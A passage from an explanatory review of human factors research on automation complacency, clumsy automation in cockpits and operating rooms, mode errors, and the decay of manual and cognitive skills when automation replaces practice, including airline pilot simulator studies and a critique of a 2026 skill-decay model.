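Only the early difference was statistically significant. The aided students detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the unaided students detected 36. The students' misses all came in the last half-hour, when five of the 20 aided students and four of the 20 unaided students missed the late conflict.

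The gap closed because the students without the aid slowed down, while the aided students stayed about as slow as they had been at first. The unaided students showed a clear vigilance decrement, taking an average of 19.8 seconds to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Neither group became significantly slower at spotting a much plainer signal, three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long monitoring mainly harms the detection of events that people have to work out by comparing information.

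They wrote that complacency might not be a serious problem over relatively short periods, but that lengthy field studies might be needed to find out whether it would develop with highly reliable equipment. They also thought the students had stayed alert because the instructions had stressed their role as a backup. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed the students' alertness to the light workload instead.

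Thackray and Touchstone described 16 aircraft as a high visual load, and the students rated the task as moderately difficult. The workload was light only in the sense that the students had no separate manual task to draw them away from the radar. The experiment also differed from the flight simulation in several other ways.

| | Thackray and Touchstone | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
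| Manual tasks alongside monitoring | None | Tracking and fuel management |
| Failures of the automation | Two in two hours | Two or seven in each ten minutes |
| Time allowed to notice a failure | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
| What the instructions stressed | Acting as a backup to the aid | Tracking and fuel, while supervising the automation |

The time allowed to notice a fault could matter a great deal. An operator who looks at the automated task once every 30 seconds would notice every fault that lasted 90 seconds but only about a third of those that lasted 10 seconds. The same habit would therefore look like good monitoring in one laboratory and complacency in the other. The comparison within the 1993 paper avoids this problem because it used the same gauges with and without the other tasks, so it is stronger evidence about workload than any comparison between the two research groups.

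The disagreement matters because evaluators should extend a session that was too short, but add the other tasks operators will have in service if the work was too simple. Doubling a quiet two-hour trial would have made operators watch for longer without giving them anything else that competed for their attention, whereas the three-task simulation exposed poor monitoring within about 20 minutes.

Thackray and Touchstone's field studies are still needed despite the workload explanation. They were concerned with equipment that almost never fails, and none of these experiments used anything nearly that reliable. The automation in the experiments missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, so people had constant reminders to watch it.

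### Load and time in one experiment

An experimenter has to vary both load and time to separate their effects. Molloy and Parasuraman did this in 1996, in sessions where the automation failed only once, either early or late. Fewer participants noticed the failure when they had other tasks to do, and fewer noticed a late failure than an early one, so load and time can both impair monitoring within the same half-hour. A single failure is also closer to how reliable equipment behaves than repeated failures are, but it gives only one result per participant, so a precise estimate requires many participants.

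Monitoring can also fail without heavy workload, as a 1999 driving simulator experiment showed. Twenty people drove both an ordinary car and a car on an automated highway, where the system drove the car in a closely spaced line of traffic. They reported less mental effort in the automated car, and physiological measures suggested that they were less alert. When the system then failed, only half of the drivers took control of the speed, which they had to do to avoid closing to 0.1 metres from the car ahead.

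These drivers had no second task to compete with the road, so the results of the flight simulation cannot explain their failure. They also had not had months of use in which to develop habits. They may not have been alert enough, or they may have seen the gap closing and expected the system to deal with it. A light workload can therefore hide the kind of complacency that depends on competing tasks, but it does not guarantee good monitoring.

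### Experienced operators

Professionals can make these errors too, even though they know how serious a failure can be and do much of the competing work with less effort. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers on a simulation with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers were more likely to miss a conflict when the aid had missed it than when they worked without an aid.

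Participants' eye movements in this experiment and others show that people look less at the underlying information when they use automation than when they work manually, according to Gouraud and colleagues. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, add that operators who missed the automation's errors looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task than operators who caught them. This is more direct evidence of reduced monitoring than a missed failure, because the two groups behaved differently before anyone knew how the trial would end.

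Where people look only partly explains these failures. Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and neither worked. People could have the information in view without taking it in, like the students who opened every reading in AutoCAMS and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Complacency occurs in both beginners and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In the flight simulation, for example, the constant group did not catch up over 100 minutes with the automation. Some kinds of training may work better than practice, as a later section discusses. Experts may still miss fewer failures than beginners. A comparison would require giving both groups the same task with the same automation, and a professional who finds a laboratory task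 easy might have more attention to spare for it than for a real shift.

Expertise in a job is also different from experience with a particular aid. An air traffic controller with 20 years of experience may use an aid for the first time on the day of an experiment. The experiment then tests whether professional skill prevents complacency, but it cannot show how 20 years of using the aid would affect the controller's monitoring.

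### Whether rare checking is a fault

Calling a missed failure "complacency" implies that the operator should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki objected that a miss does not prove this, because even an operator who divides limited attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. If the automation were perfect, the best strategy would be never to check it.

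Suppose that checking a result takes one unit of effort and that missing a failure does harm equal to 500 units. If an aid fails once in 1,000 uses, checking all 1,000 results takes 1,000 units and prevents a loss of 500, so it is not worthwhile. If the aid fails once in 100 uses, the same effort prevents a loss of 5,000. On an aircraft full of passengers, a missed failure might do a million units of harm, and checking every result would be worthwhile even if the aid failed only once in 100,000 uses. The right rate of checking therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the aid's reliability, and an operator who has to hurry may weigh the two differently from an employer or a passenger.

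Researchers responded by looking for a standard of good monitoring that does not depend on whether someone missed a failure. Merritt and colleagues describe the proposal to compare how often an operator checks with an optimal rate. They consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from an error, because the error is then both part of the definition of complacency and what complacency is supposed to explain. The AutoCAMS experiments had such a standard, but it is harder to say how often someone should look at a gauge while steering and managing fuel. Manual operators do not provide the standard either, because someone with a reasonably good aid should look less often than someone with none.

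The flight simulation partly tests whether people's checking was rational. If participants had adjusted their checking to the automation's reliability, those whose automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions should have watched more closely than those whose automation missed two, and caught a larger share of the failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. That counts against a purely rational explanation, but the subgroups were small and the researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the other tasks.

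A rational rate of checking can also become wrong without the operator knowing. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which 60 people used an aid that could lose 5% or 10% of its reliability with no warning. It examines how much reliability the aid had to lose for people to report a problem within 20 to 100 trials. A small loss is hard to notice. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a person who checks everything can expect three errors in 20 trials instead of two, which is easy to mistake for chance. In 100 trials, they can expect 15 instead of ten. Someone who checks only some of the results would need longer still to notice, so a rate of checking that suited the aid when it was new may continue long after the aid has become worse.

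Dekker and colleagues objected more broadly that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. An investigator infers that the crew were complacent from the fact that they missed a failure, then uses complacency to explain why they missed it. Parasuraman and colleagues quote a definition from NASA's database of aviation incidents that is open to this criticism, because it begins with "self-satisfaction", a state of mind that an investigator can seldom observe. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of the same database in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. People made both judgements after the event, so the figure may reflect how they classify incidents as much as what the pilots were doing.

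Experimenters can answer much of this criticism, because they decide in advance what would count as complacency. They can vary the workload and the automation's reliability, record eye movements, and check whether their predictions hold. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students with an aid would fall further behind as the session went on, but the students did not, which suggests that the idea of complacency can't explain every possible result.

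The reply works for complacency as a pattern of checking, but less well for complacency as an attitude. Merritt and colleagues tried to measure the attitude with an online questionnaire completed by 475 people. Those who were more in favour of monitoring automation gave less complacent answers about how often they would check it in imagined busy situations, with a correlation of −0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in those answers. The respondents did not monitor any real automation, so the result does not show whether people who value checking would still do it while doing three tasks at once.

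## Why automation can add work at the busiest moments

In the three-task flight simulation, other tasks drew people away from the gauges. Automation can also create distracting work. Operators have to set it up, work out what it is doing and correct it, and this work tends to arise when conditions change and they are already busy.

Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, named this pattern clumsy automation. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported a three-year study of crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

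In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) treat this problem as poor coordination between person and machine, which depends on how people use a device and what else they have to do at the time. For example, a pilot may have no trouble with a keyboard in cruise but a lot of trouble with it near a crowded airport.

### A late change of runway

An airliner's flight management computer stores the planned route and can guide the aircraft along it from shortly after take-off until landing. Pilots give it instructions through a keyboard and a screen with many pages, and they have to remember which page holds each item and exactly how to format each entry. They usually have time for this in cruise, when the computer also saves them much of the work of steering and planning the descent.

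Suppose a crew have programmed the flight computer for an approach to an airport's northern runway, and ten minutes before landing the controller moves them to the southern one. One pilot has to find the right page on the computer, select the new approach and check the route it builds. The new path may be shorter, which would leave the aircraft too high, so the pilot also has to check the planned heights and speeds. Then both pilots need to review the new approach and confirm that the autopilot will follow it.

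At 240 knots the aircraft covers four nautical miles a minute, so it travels eight miles during two minutes of typing and checking. In that time the controller may also give the crew a new heading, speed or altitude. The crew cannot stop the aircraft until they have finished, as they could if they were given a new runway before take-off.

The keyboard can also make teamwork harder. Woods and colleagues report that controls with many functions tend to make it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing and why. The second pilot may have to ask or look down at the screen, which puts both pilots' attention on the computer at once.

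Pilots in the reviewed studies often dealt with a sudden rise in workload by dropping the more complex functions and controlling the aircraft more directly, which they called "escaping" from the computer. The Flight Safety Foundation likewise advises pilots who doubt their flight path or airspeed to use simpler guidance or fly by hand, and to reprogram the automation only when they have time. This limits the peak in workload, but the crew give up the computer's help when they have most to do, and they may need manual skills they have had little chance to practise.

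### What an average hides

An average workload score can improve while the busiest part of a flight gets worse. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many minutes of work one pilot has to do during the 50 quiet minutes and the 10 busy minutes of a one-hour flight.

| | Quiet 50 minutes | Busy 10 minutes | Whole hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the computer | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| With the computer | 10 | 11 | 21 |

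The computer reduces the pilot's total work by a quarter. But in the busy period the pilot now has 11 minutes of work to do in 10 minutes, so some of it will be late, rushed or left out. A pilot who rated the flight as a whole might truthfully report that the computer had made it easier.

Total workload also doesn't show whether the pilot can choose when to do the work. Loading a route before departure may take longer than changing a runway during the descent, but the crew can load the route early or stop and come back to it. Woods and colleagues therefore consider an operator's ability to manage workload more important than the average workload.

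### A new monitor for heart surgery

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied a hospital's introduction of a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. They observed physicians during 22 anaesthesia procedures for heart and chest operations and used process tracing to reconstruct, step by step, how the physicians handled their tasks. The physicians had a series of problems with the system, which created new mental and physical burdens that tended to occur at the busiest times.

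Woods and colleagues describe what appears to be the same introduction in more detail. The physicians had previously used a separate device to display and control each sensor. The new system brought the readings together on one screen, with several windows and many menus. Physicians could arrange the display as they liked, but they sometimes had to open closely related readings one after another. They also had to clear the screen from time to time so that no window hid another they needed to watch.

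These jobs are easy to fit in while a patient is stable. When the patient's condition changes, the physician needs more information, and perhaps different readings, and so has more reason to use the menus. But the physician also has to work out what is wrong, give drugs and talk to the surgeon.

The physicians dealt with this partly by changing the system's settings, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring. They kept the readings in a fixed layout that rarely needed changing during critical periods, although this gave up much of the flexibility that was supposed to be the system's advantage. They also changed their own routines, which Cook and Woods call task tailoring. For example, they did as much as they could with the system in quiet periods and kept to a few familiar menu paths. In a sample from the first three months, they used only some of the available options.

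Watching people start to use automation in a real workplace is a good way to discover such changes, because an experimenter might not think to test for them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that simple laboratory situations may leave out parts of how people solve problems, some of which may appear only in complex situations. In the operating room, the researchers could see how the patient's needs, the physician's other tasks and the awkward menus combined.

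But observing 22 procedures cannot show how often the system caused serious difficulty or whether patients fared worse than with the old monitors. Some of the trouble may also have come from the staff's unfamiliarity with the system rather than its design. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare similar operations using the old and new equipment, and return after the staff had had much longer to learn. David Woods co-wrote both the operating-room and cockpit studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be.

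### Drug pumps that seemed to be off

Another investigation began with a series of incidents in heart surgery involving an automatic device that controlled the flow of powerful drugs into a patient's blood. The physician set a target in drops per minute, and the device counted the drops and adjusted the flow. The device had a small display and three buttons, each with several functions. Physicians might set up as many as six of them for one operation.

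The physicians used the devices most intensively while taking the patient off the heart-lung machine, when their own work was most demanding. According to Woods and colleagues, the largest number of alarms occurred then, and finding their causes was most troublesome. The device could show different messages for the same problem, depending on an operating mode that it did not display. After a run of alarms, a physician could not easily tell whether any drug had reached the patient in the meantime.

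In the incidents, the physicians believed the devices were off when they were delivering drugs. The physicians noticed the effects on the patients but did not realise the devices were causing them. They treated the effects with other therapies, and none of the patients came to harm.

The physicians' skill made up for the device's faults, so a hospital that looked only at patient outcomes would have found nothing wrong. The researchers started from known incidents, so their work shows how the device could mislead people but not how often it did.

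### How adaptation makes a system look better than it is

People who depend on an awkward system usually find ways to work around it. If anaesthetists arrange the screen before an operation and then leave it alone, they will have little trouble with the menus, and the designers will hear few complaints. Woods and colleagues call this a paradox, because users' efforts to make a system work help hide its faults from the people who could correct them.

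The problems caused by clumsy automation may therefore be easier to see in the first weeks than a year later. Suppose a hospital surveys its staff about a new system in the first month and again in the sixth, and complaints have fallen. The staff may have mastered the system, or they may have found a routine that works only for ordinary operations. The hospital cannot tell which if it tests them only on ordinary operations.

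If a fixed layout shows what the anaesthetist needs in nearly every operation, leaving the other functions unused may be sensible. But when a rare complication requires a reading that is not on the screen, the anaesthetist has to find it through menus he or she has hardly used while the patient is getting worse. Woods and colleagues call adaptations "brittle" if they work only in a narrow range of situations.

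Organisations may also overlook the problem after something has gone wrong. Researchers examined all the incidents in one medical service over six months. When an incident involved a clumsy computer system, the service's own review rarely considered how people had interacted with the system. It focused on the individuals and how they should work around the system in future.

Something similar happened in aviation. Woods and colleagues quote a writer named Seaman, who learned that training captains at British Airways had devised their own lessons to prevent one kind of error with the Airbus A320. Yet the A320 pilots he met were very reluctant to admit that the plane's design might have a shortcoming. The lessons may well have prevented errors, but they also gave the airline less reason to ask for a design change.

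### When a mode changes unexpectedly

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves. An operator makes a mode error by giving an instruction that suits one mode while the machine is in another. For example, someone might set an alarm clock for seven in the evening instead of seven in the morning.

A mode error may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot appears to have entered "33" to request a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would be only about 880 feet per minute, so the automation was set to descend nearly four times as fast. The two entries looked almost the same on the display, and the pilot had to notice a label to tell them apart.

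Modes can also change without a direct command. Another A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after its automation entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft holds its speed by raising or lowering its nose. In that mode it could not hold both the correct approach path and the chosen speed. There were at least five ways to activate the mode, three of which did not require the pilot to select it. According to Woods and colleagues, the mode changed because the pilot chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. The crew did not discover the change until ten seconds before impact.

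*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect. Surprises are most likely when the automation can act without an immediate command, the crew do not fully understand how it works, and its displays give weak feedback about what it is doing or will do next. Crews usually notice the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays. For example, they may see the aircraft fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they have less time to correct the problem, and they have to work out what the automation is doing while keeping control of the flight.

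Limited training may delay some of these surprises. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots some basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job. Pilots also tend to stay proficient in only some of the modes. A pilot could therefore fly for a long time without trouble before an unusual combination of settings exposed a gap in the pilot's knowledge. Unlike skill decay, this would not require the pilot to have forgotten anything.

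The two crashes show how serious a surprise can be, but they are poor evidence of how often surprises cause harm. Woods and Sarter found direct evidence of coordination problems while observing crews in full flight simulations. In airline service, such problems occurred occasionally. Most had no significant consequences, and only a few contributed to near misses or accidents.

### When one problem leads to others

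A change of runway gives the crew several jobs, but they know what those jobs are. An unexpected fault can be harder to deal with because its effects spread and nobody knows at first how far. Woods and Patterson (2000) call this process escalation in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*. As the trouble spreads, people have more to monitor, explain and decide. They also have to inform more colleagues and agree with them on what to do.

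Their main example is a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a flight controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. The mechanical systems team recognised a leak and had to decide quickly whether it required an abort. They calculated that the leak was below the abort limit, so the shuttle continued to orbit.

The decision gave them more work. They had to tell the flight director and the other controllers about the leak, and plan how to protect the equipment while learning more about the fault. They decided to change the order in which the power units would be shut down to help diagnose the fault, and the astronauts had to be told. Controllers of other systems and the engineers who had designed the units then contacted them with questions. A series of meetings followed about whether the leak affected the planned docking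 with the Mir space station and the return to Earth. More people were also called in to share the work, and they all needed to know what had happened so far.

Technology helped in this case. The controllers used voice loops, shared audio channels on which they could overhear one another, so many of them learned of the leak and the new plan without a separate briefing. The on-call staff had also studied the mission beforehand, so they already had the background to join in. A tool that takes little effort to use during an emergency can therefore reduce the peak workload.

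Woods and Patterson contrast this with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that diagnosed faults by applying stored knowledge. Developers had added explanations so that operators could judge the advice, but the system gave its explanation only after reaching a conclusion. This caused little difficulty in tests on problems that did not change. During a real fault, the explanation arrived while operators were testing their own ideas, watching for new failures and checking whether their actions had worked. They had to stop and compare the advice with everything else they knew, and might miss a new event while doing so. Many operators ignored the system.

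People who solve a problem together tend to explain their reasoning as they go, so that each can follow the other. An explanation given only at the end has to cover everything at once, and may come at a bad time for the person who needs it. The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it tried to automate fault diagnosis without AI. The systems added to the large amount of data that operators already faced after a fault, and the industry gave up the attempt.

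Woods and Patterson support the idea of escalation with observations from several fields, but they do not measure how steeply workload rises or how much of the rise comes from the technology. The expert systems they describe also worked very differently from current AI tools. To tell whether a current tool is clumsy in Wiener's sense, researchers would have to record when people instruct it and check or correct its output, and what else they have to do at those moments.

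## How skills decline when automation replaces practice

Pilots who give up on the flight computer during a busy approach have to navigate and control the aircraft themselves, and after years of using the computer they may have had little recent practice at either. How much skill they have lost depends on how well they first learned it, how long they have gone without practice and what kind of skill it is. Researchers have studied these factors for more than a century, mostly in people who stopped practising for reasons unrelated to automation.

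### What affects how much skill people keep

People usually keep more of a skill if they go on practising after they first get it right. Researchers call this overlearning. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a procedure without an error, five more attempts amount to 50% overlearning. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) wrote that overlearning is probably the most important influence on retention. They cite a study in which people who overlearned taking apart and reassembling a machine gun lost less of the skill. One explanation is that extra practice makes a task more automatic, so it takes less concentration.

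A perfect score at the end of training can be misleading because accuracy often reaches its maximum while people are still learning. Two technicians may both make no errors on the last day, even though one reached that level weeks earlier and the other has only just reached it. A test a year later might show a difference between them.

Some parts of a skill also last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill in scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as remembering the steps of a procedure, doing mental calculations and picturing where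 the aircraft was.

People usually relearn a skill in fewer attempts than they needed to learn it, as the earliest retention studies found. Tatel (2023) writes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that this makes decay harder to measure. If a technician controls a simulated plant badly for two minutes and well for the next 18, the session average looks good, even though the first two minutes may matter most in a real breakdown.

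### A simple decay curve

One simple description of skill loss is a curve that falls fastest at first and then levels off:

S(t) = F + (S0 − F)e^(−t/τ)

Here S(t) is a person's score after time t without practice, S0 is the score when practice stops, and F is the floor that the score approaches over time. The time constant τ (tau) sets how fast the score falls. After time τ, the score has fallen about 63% of the way from S0 to F. The number e is about 2.718.

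Suppose a technician scores 90 on a test of manual control when a plant installs an automatic controller. If the score then decays toward an invented floor of 60 with a time constant of 12 months, it falls as follows.

| Time without practice | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 89.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 month | 87.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 83.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 months | 78.2 | 11.8 |
| 12 months | 71.0 | 19.0 |
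| 24 months | 64.1 | 25.9 |

A one-week trial would almost certainly miss the technician's loss of skill, even though skill declines fastest at the start. If people's scores also change between two tests for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points, evaluators would need to test about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the loss after a week. After a year, they would need only a handful.

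Practice during the interval slows the loss. If the technician ran the plant by hand once a month, and each session brought the score back to 90, the score would never fall much below 88. With a session every six months, it would drop to about 78 before each one. These figures are probably optimistic, because a single session may not fully restore the score.

Real skills may not follow this curve. A technician may soon forget the order of steps in a restart but still handle the valves well years later. Someone who watches the automation closely and works out what it should do next may also get some mental practice that a person on leave does not.

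### What the meta-analyses found

Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 189 results from 53 articles and expressed the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Someone of average ability who loses one standard deviation performs worse than about 84% of people did at the end of training.

Their collection included tasks with little physical action, such as memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel later repeated the analysis using only studies from the same period that tested physical (motor) skills. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations from both analyses, with the number of results in parentheses.

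| Time without practice | All skills (1998 analysis) | Accuracy of motor skills (repeat analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Motor skills declined little in the first week and much more after six months or longer. Neither column rises steadily, because each row draws on different studies of different tasks. The apparent recovery between the second week and the third month therefore does not mean that people regained skill. Some rows also rest on very few results. The 1998 analysis had only three for intervals of more than a year, and its abstract gives the loss for those intervals as 1.4, while its results section gives 1.27.

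Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task, combining all the intervals. People lost less on physical tasks (0.75) than on cognitive ones (1.15), which is consistent with the 1971 pilot experiment, and much less on measures of speed (0.32) than on measures of accuracy (1.00). Losses were nearly the same on natural tasks, such as typing (0.93), and artificial ones, such as mazes (0.98). Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results, so the averages describe experimental tasks better than jobs.

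A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It developed from Tatel's dissertation and treats time as continuous instead of dividing it into bands. The average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for speed and for measures that mixed the two. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures. The dissertation gives estimates of how much of the gain remained at different times.

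| Months of little or no practice | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 15 | 5% | 42% | 39% |

These estimates assume that skill declines in a straight line. Tatel also tried curves, but they fitted the speed and mixed results no better. They fitted the accuracy results better but implied that skill increased at some point without practice, so Tatel rejected them. The decline cannot stay linear indefinitely. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, accuracy would fall by 9.6 standard deviations over ten years without practice, but training had improved it by only about 1.5. The data cannot show the shape of the decline over long periods, because only 14 of the 493 intervals in the main analysis were longer than a year and nearly half were shorter than a week.

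The estimated losses may also be too small. In 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 results, people performed better after the interval than before it, and 122 of these followed intervals of more than a week. Tatel suggests that some people relearned the skill during the test, became slower but more accurate or faster but less accurate, or had practised without the researchers reporting it.

People's accuracy declined 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when they had occasional chances to perform the task. Speed showed no clear benefit. The comparison is between different studies, so something other than practice may explain part of the difference, but it supports the idea that even infrequent practice slows the loss. Accuracy also declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones.

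In most of these studies, people learned a skill and then had little or no practice. An airline pilot may have flown by hand for years before moving to a highly automated aircraft, and the pilot still sees the instruments on every flight. The average monthly rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast that pilot's skills decline.

### Airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full flight simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the previous year, so they were flying regularly. But they had little recent practice at some of the tasks that automation now did.

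All of the pilots had learned to fly by hand using only the basic instruments, but only two said they still practised this at least sometimes. Eleven sometimes flew with the autopilot off while following the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

The pilots flew to Memphis, where most had never flown before. A copilot working for the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems. To test hand-eye skill, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival with full automation, by hand with the flight director, and by hand without it. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

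During the arrival, the pilots made speed errors on 4 of 48 assignments with full automation, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. On the final approach, which they flew only by hand, they left the correct path three times in 64 opportunities, but quickly recognised the problem and abandoned the approach.

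The pilots had more difficulty climbing away after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens at once. They made speed errors on 12 of 32 assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text says these errors were more common with the flight director, but its table appears to show the opposite. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but mostly intact.

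The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight computer. The table shows how many made a significant error at each step.

| Task | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
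| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could tune the beacon and reach it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. The more serious errors arose when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots, for example, failed to descend to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

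To test whether the pilots could recognise faults on their own, the researchers secretly disabled the usual fault warnings. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters. Those five and seven others strayed from their assigned altitude.

In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong, a fault similar to the one on the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning sounded. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the others had between four and 13 warnings.

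The results fit the idea that people lose cognitive skills faster than hand-eye skills, but they cannot show that the pilots had lost either. The researchers tested the pilots only once and had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at sorting out contradictory instruments. Pilots who said they practised this in their regular airline training did no better than the others.

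The pilots had also practised one kind of skill more than the other. Most of them still flew by hand with the flight director, but none still navigated by beacon. They may have kept more hand-eye skill because they still used some of it, not because it lasts longer.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with full automation and 7% when flying by hand without the flight director. Those whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing retain their skills better. But a pilot who is easily distracted might make more errors in a difficult test without having lost any skill. The correlation is also imprecise because it comes from 16 pilots, and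 its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Pilots with more and less recent hand-flying

Researchers can also look for skill loss by comparing pilots who have recently flown by hand with pilots who have not. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and errors during the arrival or approach, but only two of their pilots still practised without the flight director, so they had little chance of finding one. They describe their results as similar to those of Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), who studied how airline pilots' manual handling relates to their recent flying and also found some rustiness. The title of Haslbeck and Hoermann's (2016) study makes a stronger claim about hand-eye skill, that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots".

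Comparing pilots who often fly by hand with those who rarely do is hard to interpret because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a long-haul captain aged 58 flies a test approach less accurately than a short-haul first officer aged 30. The captain makes fewer landings each month, but is also older, learned to fly longer ago and flies a different type of aircraft. Any of these could explain the difference in accuracy.

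Differences in total experience may hide a loss of skill. A captain with 18,000 flight hours may still fly better than a first officer with 3,000, despite having lost more skill. Comparing only pilots of the same age, fleet and total hours would help, but the pilots who practise flying by hand most may be those who enjoy it and were better at it to begin with. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the same pilots repeatedly or by randomly assigning some to extra practice.

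### Fitting one equation to very different skills

Two papers from 2026 use mathematics to predict how long-term assistance could affect skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose an equation for human capability, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left side is the rate at which capability changes. D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, and ε is a small number that lets people start learning again from nothing. The first term on the right is learning from the work people still do, at a rate set by α, and the second is forgetting, at a rate set by β.

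If people delegate everything, D is 1 and the learning term disappears. H then follows the decay curve given earlier, but with a floor of zero. The model therefore assumes that people who delegate everything eventually lose the whole skill.

Park and colleagues estimated β from one decline in each of four fields.

| Skill | Decline they used | Period | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' exam performance | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
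| Physicians' detection of growths in the bowel | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| GPS users' spatial memory | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots' awareness of the flight | 38% | About 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The same equation fits all four declines exactly because each fit adjusts one rate to match one number. They present this as a strength, but a straight line would have fitted equally well. They acknowledge that estimates from a single point in time have "zero degrees of freedom", which means that no data remain to test the fit.

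The reported difference of about 25 times between the physicians' and pilots' rates of decline comes from comparing a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are measured per month, the physicians' rate is more than 40 times the pilots' rate. The declines are also not all the same kind. The students' 17% figure comes from a comparison with other students, so it may reflect material they never learned instead of skill they lost.

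The aviation estimate is especially weak. Park and colleagues attribute the 38% to a different paper by Casner and Schooler, but it matches the share of pilots who flew the wrong heading in the simulator (six of 16). They treat the share of pilots who failed as the percentage drop in average capability. If every pilot had become slightly worse and six had ended up just below the standard, average capability would have fallen by much less than 38%.

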